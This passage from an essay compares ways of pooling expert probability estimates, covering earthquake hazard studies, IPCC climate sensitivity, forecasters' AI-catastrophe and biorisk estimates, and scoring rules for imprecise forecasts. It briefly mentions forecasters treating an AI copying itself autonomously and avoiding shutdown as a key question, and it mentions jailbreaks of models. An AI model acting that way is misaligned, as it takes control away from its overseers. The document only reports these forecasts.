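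Such a study estimates how many times a year, on average, the shaking at a site will exceed some strength a. For each fault or zone that can produce earthquakes, analysts multiply the yearly number of earthquakes by the fraction that would shake the site harder than a. Then they add up the results:

λ(a) = ν₁F₁(a) + ν₂F₂(a) + …

Here νᵢ is the yearly number of earthquakes from source i and Fᵢ(a) is the fraction whose shaking exceeds a. The fractions depend on a ground-motion model, which predicts shaking from an earthquake's magnitude and distance. Large earthquakes are rare in the eastern United States, so experts had to rely on judgment for much of this information.

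| | Livermore | EPRI |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of earthquakes | 11 experts, questioned individually | Several teams of earth scientists, questioned as teams |
| Ground motion | 5 experts, each of whom weighted a set of models | Three models, weighted by the analysts |
| Contact among ground-motion experts | Minimal, so as not to influence them | Workshops to gather information, after which the analysts chose |

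Both studies estimated the same hazard at nearly the same sites, and each produced a family of hazard curves from which a reader could take the mean, the median or any percentile.

### How one expert can move a mean

A modest disagreement about ground motion can greatly change the estimated hazard. Suppose a source produces one sizable earthquake a century, and four of five experts use models in which the strength a lies three standard deviations above the predicted shaking. The standard calculation treats the logarithm of shaking as normally distributed, so under these models shaking exceeds a in about 0.135% of earthquakes, or about 13.5 times per million years.

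The fifth expert's model predicts shaking one standard deviation stronger, which is about 1.8 times as strong if the standard deviation is 0.6 in natural-log units. This puts a only two standard deviations above the prediction, so the rate is 227.5 per million years, nearly 17 times the other experts' rate. The median of the five rates is 13.5, but the equal-weight mean is 56.3, and the fifth expert's rate accounts for about four fifths of it.

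By 1987, Livermore had recognized that input from its ground-motion expert 5 could dominate the upper end of its results, particularly for plants built on rock, according to the Energy Department's *Seismic Working Group Meeting Of March 11 1991*. Two consultants, Martin McCann and Robin McGuire, questioned how the expert had built the model, which drew on earthquake intensity, a scale of damage and felt effects. At the sites Livermore studied, the mean of its curves generally lay above their 85th percentile.

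EPRI's mean could still be wrong. According to the same document, EPRI may have understated the uncertainty about how shaking weakens with distance. One group of analysts picked EPRI's ground-motion models, and a single group will usually show less disagreement than five experts who have barely spoken to each other.

The Department of Energy had its own facilities to protect and could not wait for the two studies to be reconciled. According to its *Editorial Comments* (1992), the department started from the median as the most stable estimate and added an allowance for uncertainty, using only the 15th to 85th percentiles of both studies. For example, under a lognormal distribution, if the 85th percentile is five times the median, the mean is about 3.3 times the median, however extreme the studies' curves are above the 85th percentile.

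Livermore questioned its experts again to get better estimates of their uncertainty, and updated its hazard estimates for 69 plant sites (Sobel 1994). The revised means were generally lower than those of 1989.

These corrections were possible because Livermore had kept the individual experts' results. Analysts could recalculate the hazard with four of the five ground-motion experts to see how much the fifth had contributed. If the laboratory had published only the mean, it would have looked like a finding about earthquakes, and readers could not have seen how much it depended on one expert's judgment.

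### When to discount an outlier

In 1993 the NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to find a better method. Its members were Budnitz and his six co-authors. They concluded that the differences between hazard studies were due more to procedure than to seismology.

Some of the disagreement arose only because experts used different definitions or scales. "Distance" can mean the distance to an earthquake's epicenter or to the nearest part of the rupture, and seismologists use several magnitude scales. Budnitz and colleagues therefore want experts to agree on definitions, compare their data and explain one another's reasoning before anyone records a probability. After one of the committee's workshops, a participant found it "astonishing how much everyone now agrees".

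One proposal for the most contentious questions is for a facilitator, either one person or a small team, to ask each expert for two estimates. First the expert weighs all the competing models and gives a personal estimate with its uncertainty. Then the expert estimates what the whole community of informed specialists would think if it had gone through the same process. An expert can reasonably answer that the community's estimate would be higher than their own.

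Stewart and Ojea Quintana, following Levi, complain that no member of a group holds the group's average. The committee's workshops provide a partial answer. Ground-motion experts disagreed about which model they would choose if they could use only one, but they assigned remarkably similar weights to the full range of models. They could therefore share a weighted average as a description of the state of knowledge while favoring different models. The facilitator should seek this kind of agreement and not press anyone to agree about the earthquakes themselves.

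The committee calls an expert an outlier if the expert's interpretation is far from everyone else's and the facilitator and the rest of the panel find that neither data nor reasoning supports it. In one past study, an expert was certain that earthquakes of intensity XII, the top of the scale, could occur throughout the northwestern United States. On a panel of five, equal weighting would give that view a fifth of the total weight. If only one specialist in a hundred would hold it, Budnitz and colleagues suggest a weight of 1/100.

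They also consider an expert who acts as an advocate and gives weight to only one model. If a panel of n experts were enlarged by adding a second copy of everyone except the advocate, the advocate would deserve a weight of 1/(2n − 1), which is 1/9 for an original panel of five. In the earlier example, the answer depends largely on the weight chosen.

| Weight on the fifth expert | Mean rate per million years |
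|---|---|
| 1/5 | 56.3 |
| 1/9 | 37.3 |
| 1/100 | 15.6 |
| 0 | 13.5 |

The number of specialists who share a view is a fair description of a profession, but it is weaker evidence about the hazard, since they may all rely on the same data. Whether an expert counts as an outlier must therefore depend mainly on the second condition, that the expert cannot defend the estimate. A lone expert with good evidence is not an outlier under this definition.

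The procedure also gives alarming estimates more scrutiny than reassuring ones. Budnitz and colleagues advise against spending time on an expert whose hazard estimate is unusually low, since it barely changes the mean. This is practical, but if the panel reports a set, an unsupported low estimate matters because it sets the bottom of the range.

The committee recommends that a panel agree beforehand on grounds for removing a member. It reproduces a list from a study of the proposed nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain. The grounds on that list concern conduct, namely refusing to consider more than one theory, failing to do the work, or being hostile to colleagues, and do not include giving an unusual estimate. A National Academies panel that reviewed the committee's work thought the committee's most important message was that choosing experts wisely and leading their discussions skillfully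 makes a study better.

### The center, body and range

The goal in the 1997 guidance was to represent the views of the informed technical community. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies*, published in 2018, instead sets the goal of representing the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations". The center is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range extends to the upper and lower limits of what is defensible.

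A technical integration team decides what counts as defensible. In the first phase, it collects all the data, models and methods that might matter, including those of people it disagrees with, and invites proponents of competing models to defend them at a workshop. In the second, it builds its own model of the hazard, usually as a tree whose branches are weighted alternative assumptions. It has to give written reasons for the weights and for leaving anything out.

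The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tells the team to remove interpretations that the team finds not credible. It also forbids the common compromise of keeping an indefensible model at a very low weight to appear inclusive. Even a very low weight can distort the mean. In the table above, the fifth expert has a weight of just 1% but still raises the mean by about 16%, from 13.5 to 15.6, and a more extreme model could raise it much more. The expert who was certain about intensity XII might have kept a weight of 1/100 in 1997, but under the 2018 guidance the team should either defend that view or drop it.

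Experts can also make the range too narrow. They tend to be overconfident, to stay close to the first number they see, and to consider only published models. The guidance suggests simple precautions, such as having analysts divide early results by a reference value before showing them to the team, so that nobody becomes attached to a particular hazard level before the work is done.

The NRC concedes that no calculation can show whether a team has set the limits of its range correctly, and adds that if such a test existed, the study would be unnecessary. Instead, an independent peer review panel follows the project from the start and must confirm in a closing letter that the team considered the relevant evidence and justified its choices. This checks the process, but a careful process can still produce a wrong range. The panel's independence matters a great deal because the organization that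 commissions the study, often the plant's owner, has an interest in the answer.

These teams produce a weighted distribution over hazard curves, which contains more information than a set of probabilities. If a team is unsure about a defensible model, it can give that model a small weight. A report that gives only a set must either include an estimate or exclude it, and under maxmin a single included estimate can determine the decision. A set therefore needs a rule for including estimates even more than an average does. The rule should specify what an evaluator must show to have an estimate included, who judges that, and where readers can find the excluded estimates.

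### Why regulators still use a mean

Federal rules require a plant's owner to address the uncertainty in the earthquake estimate, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2012 guidance. Yet engineers have to build the plant to one standard. The Department of Energy's *Natural Phenomena Hazards Assessment Criteria* (2002) requires designs for that department's own facilities to use the mean hazard curve.

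The mean has an advantage over the median here because the mean of a total equals the sum of the means of its parts. Suppose three experts each estimate the rates of damaging shaking from two faults, in events per 100,000 years.

| | Fault 1 | Fault 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Expert 2 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Expert 3 | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Median | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Mean | 4 | 4 | 8 |

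An engineer who adds the two medians gets 2, although two of the three experts put the total at 11. Adding the two means gives 8, which is the mean of the three experts' totals. The difference matters in any calculation of a plant's total risk, because plants face many sources of earthquakes, plus floods and equipment failures.

A mean also combines the randomness of earthquakes and the experts' ignorance about them into one number. Someone who accepts the weights and wants to minimize expected losses needs only that number to decide. Budnitz and colleagues still insist that the study work out both kinds of uncertainty, because otherwise the mean will be wrong. They let each sponsor choose whether to emphasize the mean or the median.

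The NRC's 1997 guide for siting new plants set the target in terms of median hazard, on which the two 1989 studies agreed more closely than on the mean. The 2007 replacement returned to the mean. By then the SSHAC process offered some control over the inputs to the mean, so a high value was less likely to come from one unsupported opinion.

In 2012 EPRI, the Department of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a joint model of earthquake sources in the central and eastern United States to replace the two rival models from the 1980s. Plant owners used SSHAC studies of this kind when the NRC ordered them to reassess their plants' earthquake hazard after the 2011 Fukushima disaster.

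### A best estimate withdrawn

Climate scientists have had a similar dispute about climate sensitivity, which is how much the average surface temperature would eventually rise if carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Heal and Millner (2015) observe that climate scientists routinely represent their knowledge as a set of probability distributions, each consistent within some model of the climate. Researchers have few chances to verify the models, so choosing among them can't be entirely objective.

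The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has changed the form of its report twice since 2007.

| IPCC report | Best estimate | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | About 3°C | 2 to 4.5°C |
| 2013 | None | 1.5 to 4.5°C |
| 2021 | 3°C | 2.5 to 4°C |

In 2013 the panel said it could give no best estimate because the lines of evidence and the individual studies did not agree. Estimates based on the warming since the 19th century were often near 2°C, while climate models averaged about 3.2°C.

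The IPCC called the range of 1.5 to 4.5°C "likely", meaning that it had a probability of at least 66%. Because the IPCC assigned this probability, the range was not a set in Stewart and Ojea Quintana's sense. In the NRC's terms, the IPCC gave a range and part of the body but no center.

When assessors declined to give a number for climate sensitivity, people still used one. The US government, for instance, kept calculating the social cost of carbon from a distribution with a median of 3°C. An economic model can't run without some value or distribution for climate sensitivity, so modelers will choose one if the assessors don't provide it.

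### Deciding with twenty distributions

An alternative was to give the economic model all the distributions at once. In *Scientific ambiguity and climate policy*, Millner, Dietz and Heal (2013) took about twenty conflicting distributions for climate sensitivity, collected by the climate scientist Malte Meinshausen, and put them into DICE, a model of the economy and the climate. They then compared preset policies for cutting emissions, valuing each with the smooth model, which averages across the distributions but gives more weight to bad results.

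"Scientific Ambiguity and Climate Policy" shows that cutting emissions becomes more valuable as aversion to ambiguity increases. This added value, called an ambiguity premium, can be very large in some plausible cases. In those cases, ambiguity aversion has an effect on welfare comparable to that of other parameters that economists have studied much more.

The size of the premium depends on how much harm very high temperatures do. Suppose one scientist is sure of 3°C of warming, and another gives a 75% chance of 2°C and a 25% chance of 6°C. Both expect 3°C on average. If the loss is 0.25% of income times the square of the warming, the first scientist expects a loss of 2.25% and the second 3%, so it hardly matters whom one believes. If the loss at 6°C is 50% instead of 9%, the first scientist still expects a loss of 2.25%, but the second expects about 13.3%. A decision maker who dislikes ambiguity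 has much more reason to act in the second case, even though the scientists' disagreement about the climate is the same.

Millner, Dietz and Heal's earlier working paper, *Ambiguity and Climate Policy* (2010), showed that greater aversion to ambiguity can lead to more or less abatement of emissions, depending on the details of the model. Abatement works like insurance only if it helps most in the scenarios that are worst to begin with. KeAi's *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions* (2025) describes a newer model, by Peixin Liu and others, with three sources of ambiguity. In that model, aversion to ambiguity increased abatement when the ambiguity was about climate sensitivity or economic damage, but reduced it when the ambiguity was about the cost of abatement.

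The twenty distributions again raise the question of which estimates to include. Each came from published research, but some studies drew on overlapping data, so equal weights count a popular method several times. A SSHAC-style integration team would first have asked which distributions their authors could still defend.

### How the range narrowed

Steven Sherwood and 24 co-authors asked roughly that question in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (2020). To make sure that everyone was estimating the same thing, they first chose one definition of climate sensitivity, based on about 150 years of warming after a sudden increase in carbon dioxide, and converted the evidence to match.

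They used three lines of evidence: the physics of feedbacks, above all how clouds respond to warming; the temperature record since the 19th century; and the climate of the distant past, including the last ice age. Better observations and detailed simulations had made it seem much more likely that changes in clouds add to warming. Researchers had also found a reason the temperature record gave low estimates. Parts of the Pacific and the Southern Ocean had warmed little so far, which temporarily held back global warming. When the team allowed for this, the record supported 2°C less strongly.

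Sherwood and his co-authors then combined the lines of evidence by Bayes' rule instead of averaging their conclusions. Suppose one line gives 2°C with a standard deviation of 1°C and another gives 4°C with the same standard deviation. An equal-weight average of the two distributions is centered on 3°C with a standard deviation of about 1.4°C, wider than either. If the lines are independent and the starting assumptions favor no value, multiplying the likelihoods also gives 3°C, but with a standard deviation of only 0.7°C. The spread is narrower because Bayes' rule treats the two results as imperfect measurements of the same quantity rather than as rival opinions.

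The narrower range would be overconfident if both lines of evidence shared an error, because the calculation assumes they are independent. The team therefore repeated the calculation under other assumptions. The 66% range was 2.6 to 3.9°C in the main calculation and stayed within 2.3 to 4.5°C in the alternatives. The 95th percentile was more sensitive, rising from 4.7°C to 5.7°C in one of the tests.

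The IPCC drew on this work in 2021 when it restored a best estimate of 3°C and halved the width of its likely range. Several new climate models had sensitivities above 5°C, and the panel stopped counting the models' own sensitivities as direct evidence, although it still used models to interpret observations. The range therefore narrowed partly because the evidence had improved and partly because the panel no longer used the models' sensitivities to set its limits.

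The IPCC's best estimate in 2021 was 3°C, the same as in 2007 and the midpoint of its 2013 range. Anyone who had used 3°C in 2013, despite the IPCC's caution, would have matched the 2021 estimate. But they could not have known in 2013 how far to trust that number, and the range had just widened. A panel that publishes a range should therefore expect that it could widen or narrow, and should say which evidence would change it.

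AI evaluators could copy much of this, but they will have less time. The IPCC needed eight years to restore its best estimate, and the joint earthquake model came 23 years after the two studies of 1989. Companies replace AI models within months, so the range of risk estimates for one model may never narrow while that model is in use. Evidence about how often criminals attempt an attack, or how well safeguards hold up, can carry over to the next model, so further work on those questions could narrow the estimates.

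## Forecasters who disagree about AI catastrophe

Twenty-two people spent eight weeks in the spring of 2023 trying to work out why they disagreed about the danger from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict important events, had recruited 11 "skeptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. The concerned participants were specialists recommended by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism community. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

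All participants estimated the probability of the same event, an existential catastrophe due to AI by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Each group learned to summarize the other's arguments well, but their estimates barely changed.

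| Median estimate | Skeptics | Concerned | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, before discussion | 0.10% | 25% | 12.55% | 1.58% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, after discussion | 0.12% | 20% | 10.06% | 1.55% |
| Severe harm within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 35% | 34.6% |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to the attention AI risk had received since the release of GPT-4, not to the skeptics' arguments. A larger tournament that FRI ran in 2022 had a similar result. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion there didn't materially change either side's views, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

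### An average between two camps

The arithmetic mean after discussion is about 10%, which is 84 times the skeptics' median and half the concerned group's. The geometric mean is 13 times the skeptics' median and one-thirteenth of the concerned group's. Neither average describes a typical member of either group, though some individual may well have given a figure near one of them. Levi had this situation in mind when he complained that an average is a new opinion.

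The arithmetic mean also depends on whom FRI invited. With 20 skeptics at 0.12% and two concerned participants at 20%, the mean would have been about 1.9%. FRI chose equal numbers of skeptical and concerned participants to study their disagreement, so the equal weights don't mean that informed people split evenly.

The reasons behind the estimates are even harder to average. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to find cruxes, near-term questions whose answers would change their view of the long-term risk. One of the best was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself autonomously and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of participants, learning the answer would be expected to shrink the gap between their estimates from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points, or by roughly 5%. Near-term economic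 effects and many measures of AI progress weren't strong cruxes.

The groups also agreed that powerful AI was likely. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass humans at everything, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median skeptic expected this in 2450. The midpoint of these dates is about 2248, which neither group argued for.

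When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, including a halving of the population or very low human well-being, the medians were only ten points apart. For that question, an average is a fair summary, and the choice of average makes little difference.

The choice of report doesn't always change the decision. One skeptic thought policy should respond in the same way to a 1% chance and a 25% chance that most of humanity dies, because both were "too damn high". Suppose a safety measure cuts the risk of catastrophe by a tenth and has no dangers of its own, and count a catastrophe as a loss of 100. The measure is worth 0.012 at the skeptics' median and 2 at the concerned group's. If it costs 0.01, everyone should want it. If it costs 0.5, someone who uses the arithmetic mean adopts it, because they value it at about 1, but someone who uses the geometric mean does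 not. A maxmin decision maker would adopt it at any cost up to 2.

FRI published the two medians separately. Its research director, Ezra Karger, explained the thinking behind its work in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He said that people who debate policy already rely on implicit forecasts, and that figures from experts and from accurate forecasters give them an explicit place to start, even though "they might both be wrong".

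### The probability of an AI-enabled epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked about a nearer and less extreme event. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again on the assumption that AI had reached certain capabilities. The study reports the median expert's answers.

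| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of nonexperts to synthesize influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

By these figures, the safeguards would undo about nine tenths of the increase from the influenza capability. They include protection against jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions, and a legal requirement that companies making synthetic DNA check their customers and orders.

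The troubleshooting assumption soon came true. FRI and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model matched the virologists in April 2025, which most participants hadn't expected until after 2030. If the experts' answers are taken literally, their estimate should then have been 1.5%.

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after o3 had passed the test. The median was again 0.3%, even though their question about 2028 also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, which can only make the event more likely. The panels had different members, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests caution about the fivefold increase. Experts' estimates of the risk if a model were to pass a test may be a poor guide to their estimates after one does.

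The median also leaves out much of the disagreement. A quarter of the 77 forecasters gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more, so even the middle half of the panel covered a 200-fold range. The narrow-looking bars in the earlier study's chart of risk estimates are confidence intervals for the median. They show how precisely the sample estimates the median, not how far apart the forecasters' estimates are. The arithmetic mean would capture more of the high estimates, but a single respondent at 20% would add about 0.26 percentage points to it.

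Individual forecasters are also uncertain, though perhaps less than they should be. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the yearly probability that a lone attacker or tiny group would start an epidemic, and had six experts and five superforecasters review the figures. The reviewers' median was 0.1%, and a typical reviewer's 90% range was 0.01% to 1%, a 100-fold spread. Parry and colleagues studied different events and people, but if their forecasters' ranges were similarly wide, many of them would have found one another's best estimates implausible. A panel could check this directly by asking each member for a range as well as a best estimate.

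### When everyone errs in the same direction

A narrow set of wrong estimates gives the reader no warning, unlike wide disagreement, and the 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has since produced several such sets. In the tournament, 169 superforecasters and domain experts forecast AI progress, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had an answer. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities that each group had given to what AI later achieved.

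| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred. For the Olympiad, keeping both figures would have given a range of 2.3% to 8.6%, so even a maxmin decision maker who feared rapid progress would have planned for a probability of at most 8.6%.

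An event with a probability of 8.6% does sometimes happen, so no single result shows that a range of probabilities was wrong. The four AI results also aren't independent, since one burst of progress could produce them all. The tournament's climate questions give a clearer case, because they asked for quantities. The two groups' median forecasts for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity were $3.50 and $4.50 a kilogram, but the actual cost was $7.50.

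Parry and colleagues also asked their panel to predict the results of the 153-participant laboratory trial that CSIS cites. The median superforecaster predicted that 16% of novices with access to AI would complete the three main tasks, and the median virologist predicted 40%, with the biosecurity experts in between. The true figure was 5.2%, slightly lower than the 6.6% for novices who had only the internet. Forecasters had underestimated AI on benchmarks but overestimated it in the laboratory, so a company that raised every estimate to correct for the Olympiad error would have made the laboratory error worse.

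These ranges come from group medians, which are a kind of average. Some of the 169 participants in the tournament may have expected the Olympiad result, and a set of all the individual forecasts would have included theirs. This is a good reason to publish individual estimates, although doing so won't help when the whole field relies on one mistaken assumption.

Comparing the panel's estimates with an outside forecast can expose such an assumption. In the tournament, individual forecasters did no better than rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. A report on AI risk could print a simple trend forecast next to the evaluators' estimates, and a large gap between them would at least prompt someone to ask why.

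Forecasters agreed more closely after Parry and colleagues told them the trial's results and showed them one another's forecasts. When 65 of them answered again, the median probability of an outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the middle half of the estimates covered a notably narrower range. Since participants saw the results and the other forecasts together, it's unclear how much of the change came from learning and how much from conformity. Still, eight weeks of argument in 2023 had narrowed disagreement less, which fits Stewart and Ojea Quintana's view that people should settle disagreements by inquiry.

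### The accuracy argument for averaging

Averaging forecasts has a mathematical advantage even if no one believes the average. Suppose we penalize a forecast p by its squared error, (p − x)², where x is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Two forecasters say 0.1 and 0.5, and the event occurs. Their penalties are 0.81 and 0.25, which average 0.53. The mean forecast, 0.3, has a penalty of only 0.49.

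The difference of 0.04 is exactly the variance of the two forecasts. For any group with mean forecast p̄,

average of (pᵢ − x)² = (p̄ − x)² + average of (pᵢ − p̄)².

The last term doesn't contain x, so the mean has the same advantage if the event doesn't occur. In that case the forecasters' average penalty is 0.13 and the mean's is 0.09. A reader who doesn't know which forecaster to trust, and would otherwise pick one at random, can therefore expect a lower penalty from using the mean, whether or not the event occurs.

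The tournament gives some practical support for combining forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasts. That gain is large compared with the 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups of participants. There was weak evidence that the combined forecasts beat the no-change rule, but they didn't beat the trend.

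But the mean forecast is only guaranteed to do better than the members do on average. The forecaster who said 0.5 had a penalty of 0.25, far lower than the mean's 0.49. The advantage also nearly disappears when everyone makes the same mistake. For the Olympiad, the penalties for 2.3% and 8.6% average about 0.895, and the mean forecast of 5.45% has a penalty of about 0.894.

The argument also doesn't settle which average to use. Under the logarithmic score, another standard measure, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The geometric pool then has its own fixed advantage over the average member. For forecasts of 0.1 and 0.5, the pool is 0.25, and its penalty is about 0.11 below the forecasters' average whether or not the event occurs. Both averages have a guarantee of this type, but for the two camps of 2023 the arithmetic mean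 is 10% and the geometric pool after rescaling is about 1.7%.

This is still the best argument for averaging, because it shows that averaging helps readers without special knowledge. But it doesn't justify publishing *only* an average, since readers can compute the mean from the individual forecasts.

### Why sets are hard to score

Squared error also rewards honesty. Someone who believes the probability is 30% minimizes her expected penalty by reporting 30%. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. A panel can use such a rule to pay or rank its members without giving them a reason to misreport their estimates.

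No such rule works for sets of probabilities. Suppose a rule uses squared error for single probabilities, and we want to add a penalty for the report "10% to 90%". Someone who believes exactly 10% or exactly 90% expects a penalty of 0.09 from reporting honestly. A forecaster who is unsure over the whole range will report it honestly only if its expected penalty is no higher than that of any single number under *every* probability in her set. The range's expected penalty must therefore be at most 0.09 at both 10% and 90%.

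The expected penalty at 50% is halfway between those two values, so it can't exceed 0.09 either. But someone who firmly believes 50% expects a penalty of 0.25 if she reports it, so she would do better to pretend to be unsure. A rule with penalties low enough to make the unsure forecaster honest therefore gives the confident one an incentive to lie.

In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) prove in general that a fixed scoring rule that never makes honesty a disadvantage must give every forecast the same score. By their account, Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane showed in 2012 that any such rule must either weaken the incentive for honesty or let a more precise forecast dominate some imprecise ones.

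Parry and colleagues could score people's ranges for the laboratory trial because the success rate later became known. Ranges for the *probability* of a catastrophe are difficult to score this way, because nobody ever observes that probability, only whether the catastrophe happens.

Singh and colleagues get around the problem by involving the decision maker who will use the forecast. An unsure forecaster can't rank the possible reports because the ranking depends on which of her probabilities she uses. The decision maker can help by announcing in advance a rule for turning her set of probabilities into a decision, and by giving her a share of the outcome. But announcing a single rule isn't enough. If the forecaster knows that the decision maker will use only the worst case, she loses nothing by reporting just the probability that produces it.

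So the decision maker instead announces a lottery over weightings and draws one after the forecaster has reported. Suppose the forecaster's honest range is 10% to 50%, and the drawn weighting puts a quarter of the weight on the low end. The decision maker then acts on 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 50% = 40%. If the forecaster had reported 10% to 30%, the decision maker would have acted on 25%, which the forecaster herself would consider wrong under that weighting. Since any weighting might be drawn, she can't safely misreport either end. Singh and colleagues prove that reporting honestly is then strictly better than misreporting.

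This removes an important objection to sets, but it requires the forecaster to accept the drawn weighting as the way to resolve her own doubts, and the decision maker to act, or at least pay, according to a random draw. A safety regulator might find that hard to defend in public. The best decision also has to differ between the probabilities the payment is meant to distinguish. In the earlier release example, full release is the best option at both 0.1% and 1%, so a payment based on that choice alone wouldn't reveal which of the two an evaluator believed. Finally, the method rewards one forecaster for reporting her own doubts, but it doesn't show whether a panel's combined range is too wide or too narrow.

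### Can rare catastrophes supply a track record?

Both the accuracy argument and the payment schemes require someone to learn how things turned out. After an existential catastrophe, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. If no catastrophe happened, people would learn little about which forecasts were better. Suppose someone thinks the skeptics' 0.12% and the concerned group's 20% equally credible, and the year 2100 arrives without a catastrophe. That outcome is only about 1.25 times as likely under the skeptics' estimate as under the concerned group's, so the chance that the skeptics had the better estimate rises from 50% to about 56%.

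People would survive an epidemic to score the forecasts, but it could take centuries to learn which forecaster was right. Two forecasters at the lower and upper quartiles of Parry and colleagues' panel would put the risk at 0.005% and 1% a year. It would take about 300 years without such an epidemic to favor the lower estimate by 20 to 1, even if the risk stayed constant, which it won't while AI keeps changing. One epidemic would favor the higher estimate by 200 to 1. The record would therefore provide little evidence until the event that everyone wanted to prevent. Safeguards make the record harder to interpret, because a decade without an epidemic could mean that the warnings were wrong or that people heeded them.

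Scoring people on nearer-term questions has not so far shown whose long-term risk estimates to trust. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with participants' views of long-term risk. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate across all the questions, although the superforecasters did worse on AI progress, which might seem to favor the specialists' more pessimistic view of AI risk. In Parry and colleagues' survey, the 15 people who best predicted the laboratory trial gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole panel. This is weak evidence of a link between accuracy and lower risk estimates, because the group was small and its estimates still had an interquartile range of 0.01% to more than 0.7%.

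More of the tournament's questions, and most of those from the 2023 project, will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much a group that proves right about 2030 should be trusted about 2100. Their finding that the best cruxes close only about a twentieth of the gap suggests that being right about 2030 should not earn a group much trust about 2100.

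A track record can still help with parts of the estimate. Suppose forecasters break the risk into steps, as in the table for evaluators A, B and C. For the steps a panel can check, such as what a model can do, it could give more weight to the forecasters who have been accurate. It could keep the full set of estimates for the other steps. The panel could also check forecasts of damage for harms that happen often, such as the AI-assisted cyberattacks that another group of experts has estimated.

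## Nine cybersecurity experts estimating the harm from AI-assisted attacks

In December 2025 the research group SaferAI published estimates of the economic damage that attackers could do with help from AI. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modeled nine attack scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by governments. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The work was so slow that the experts made estimates for only one scenario, in which a moderately capable criminal group extorts money from small companies with ransomware. For the other eight, the team used an AI model to simulate experts.

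The risk model for each scenario multiplies four factors:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

An attack succeeds only if each of several steps succeeds, so the probability of success is itself a product. The team first used past incidents and statistics to estimate each factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. It then asked the experts how AI would change these estimates.

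The questions described AI's abilities through tasks from two benchmarks, one made of hacking puzzles and the other of real software flaws. A typical question was how likely a step would be to succeed if a certain task were the hardest that the attackers' AI could solve. With ten factors and five levels of difficulty, each expert faced up to 50 such questions. For each one, the expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. After a first round, superforecasters led an online discussion, and the experts then answered again on their own.

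All nine were therefore estimating harm from the same attack, under the same assumptions about AI. But Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that experts who estimate one narrow step may each imagine a different way of carrying it out. The study also assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, and doesn't model in detail how defenders would respond. If safeguards kept attackers from using the AI, the real damage would be lower.

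### Pooling whole models

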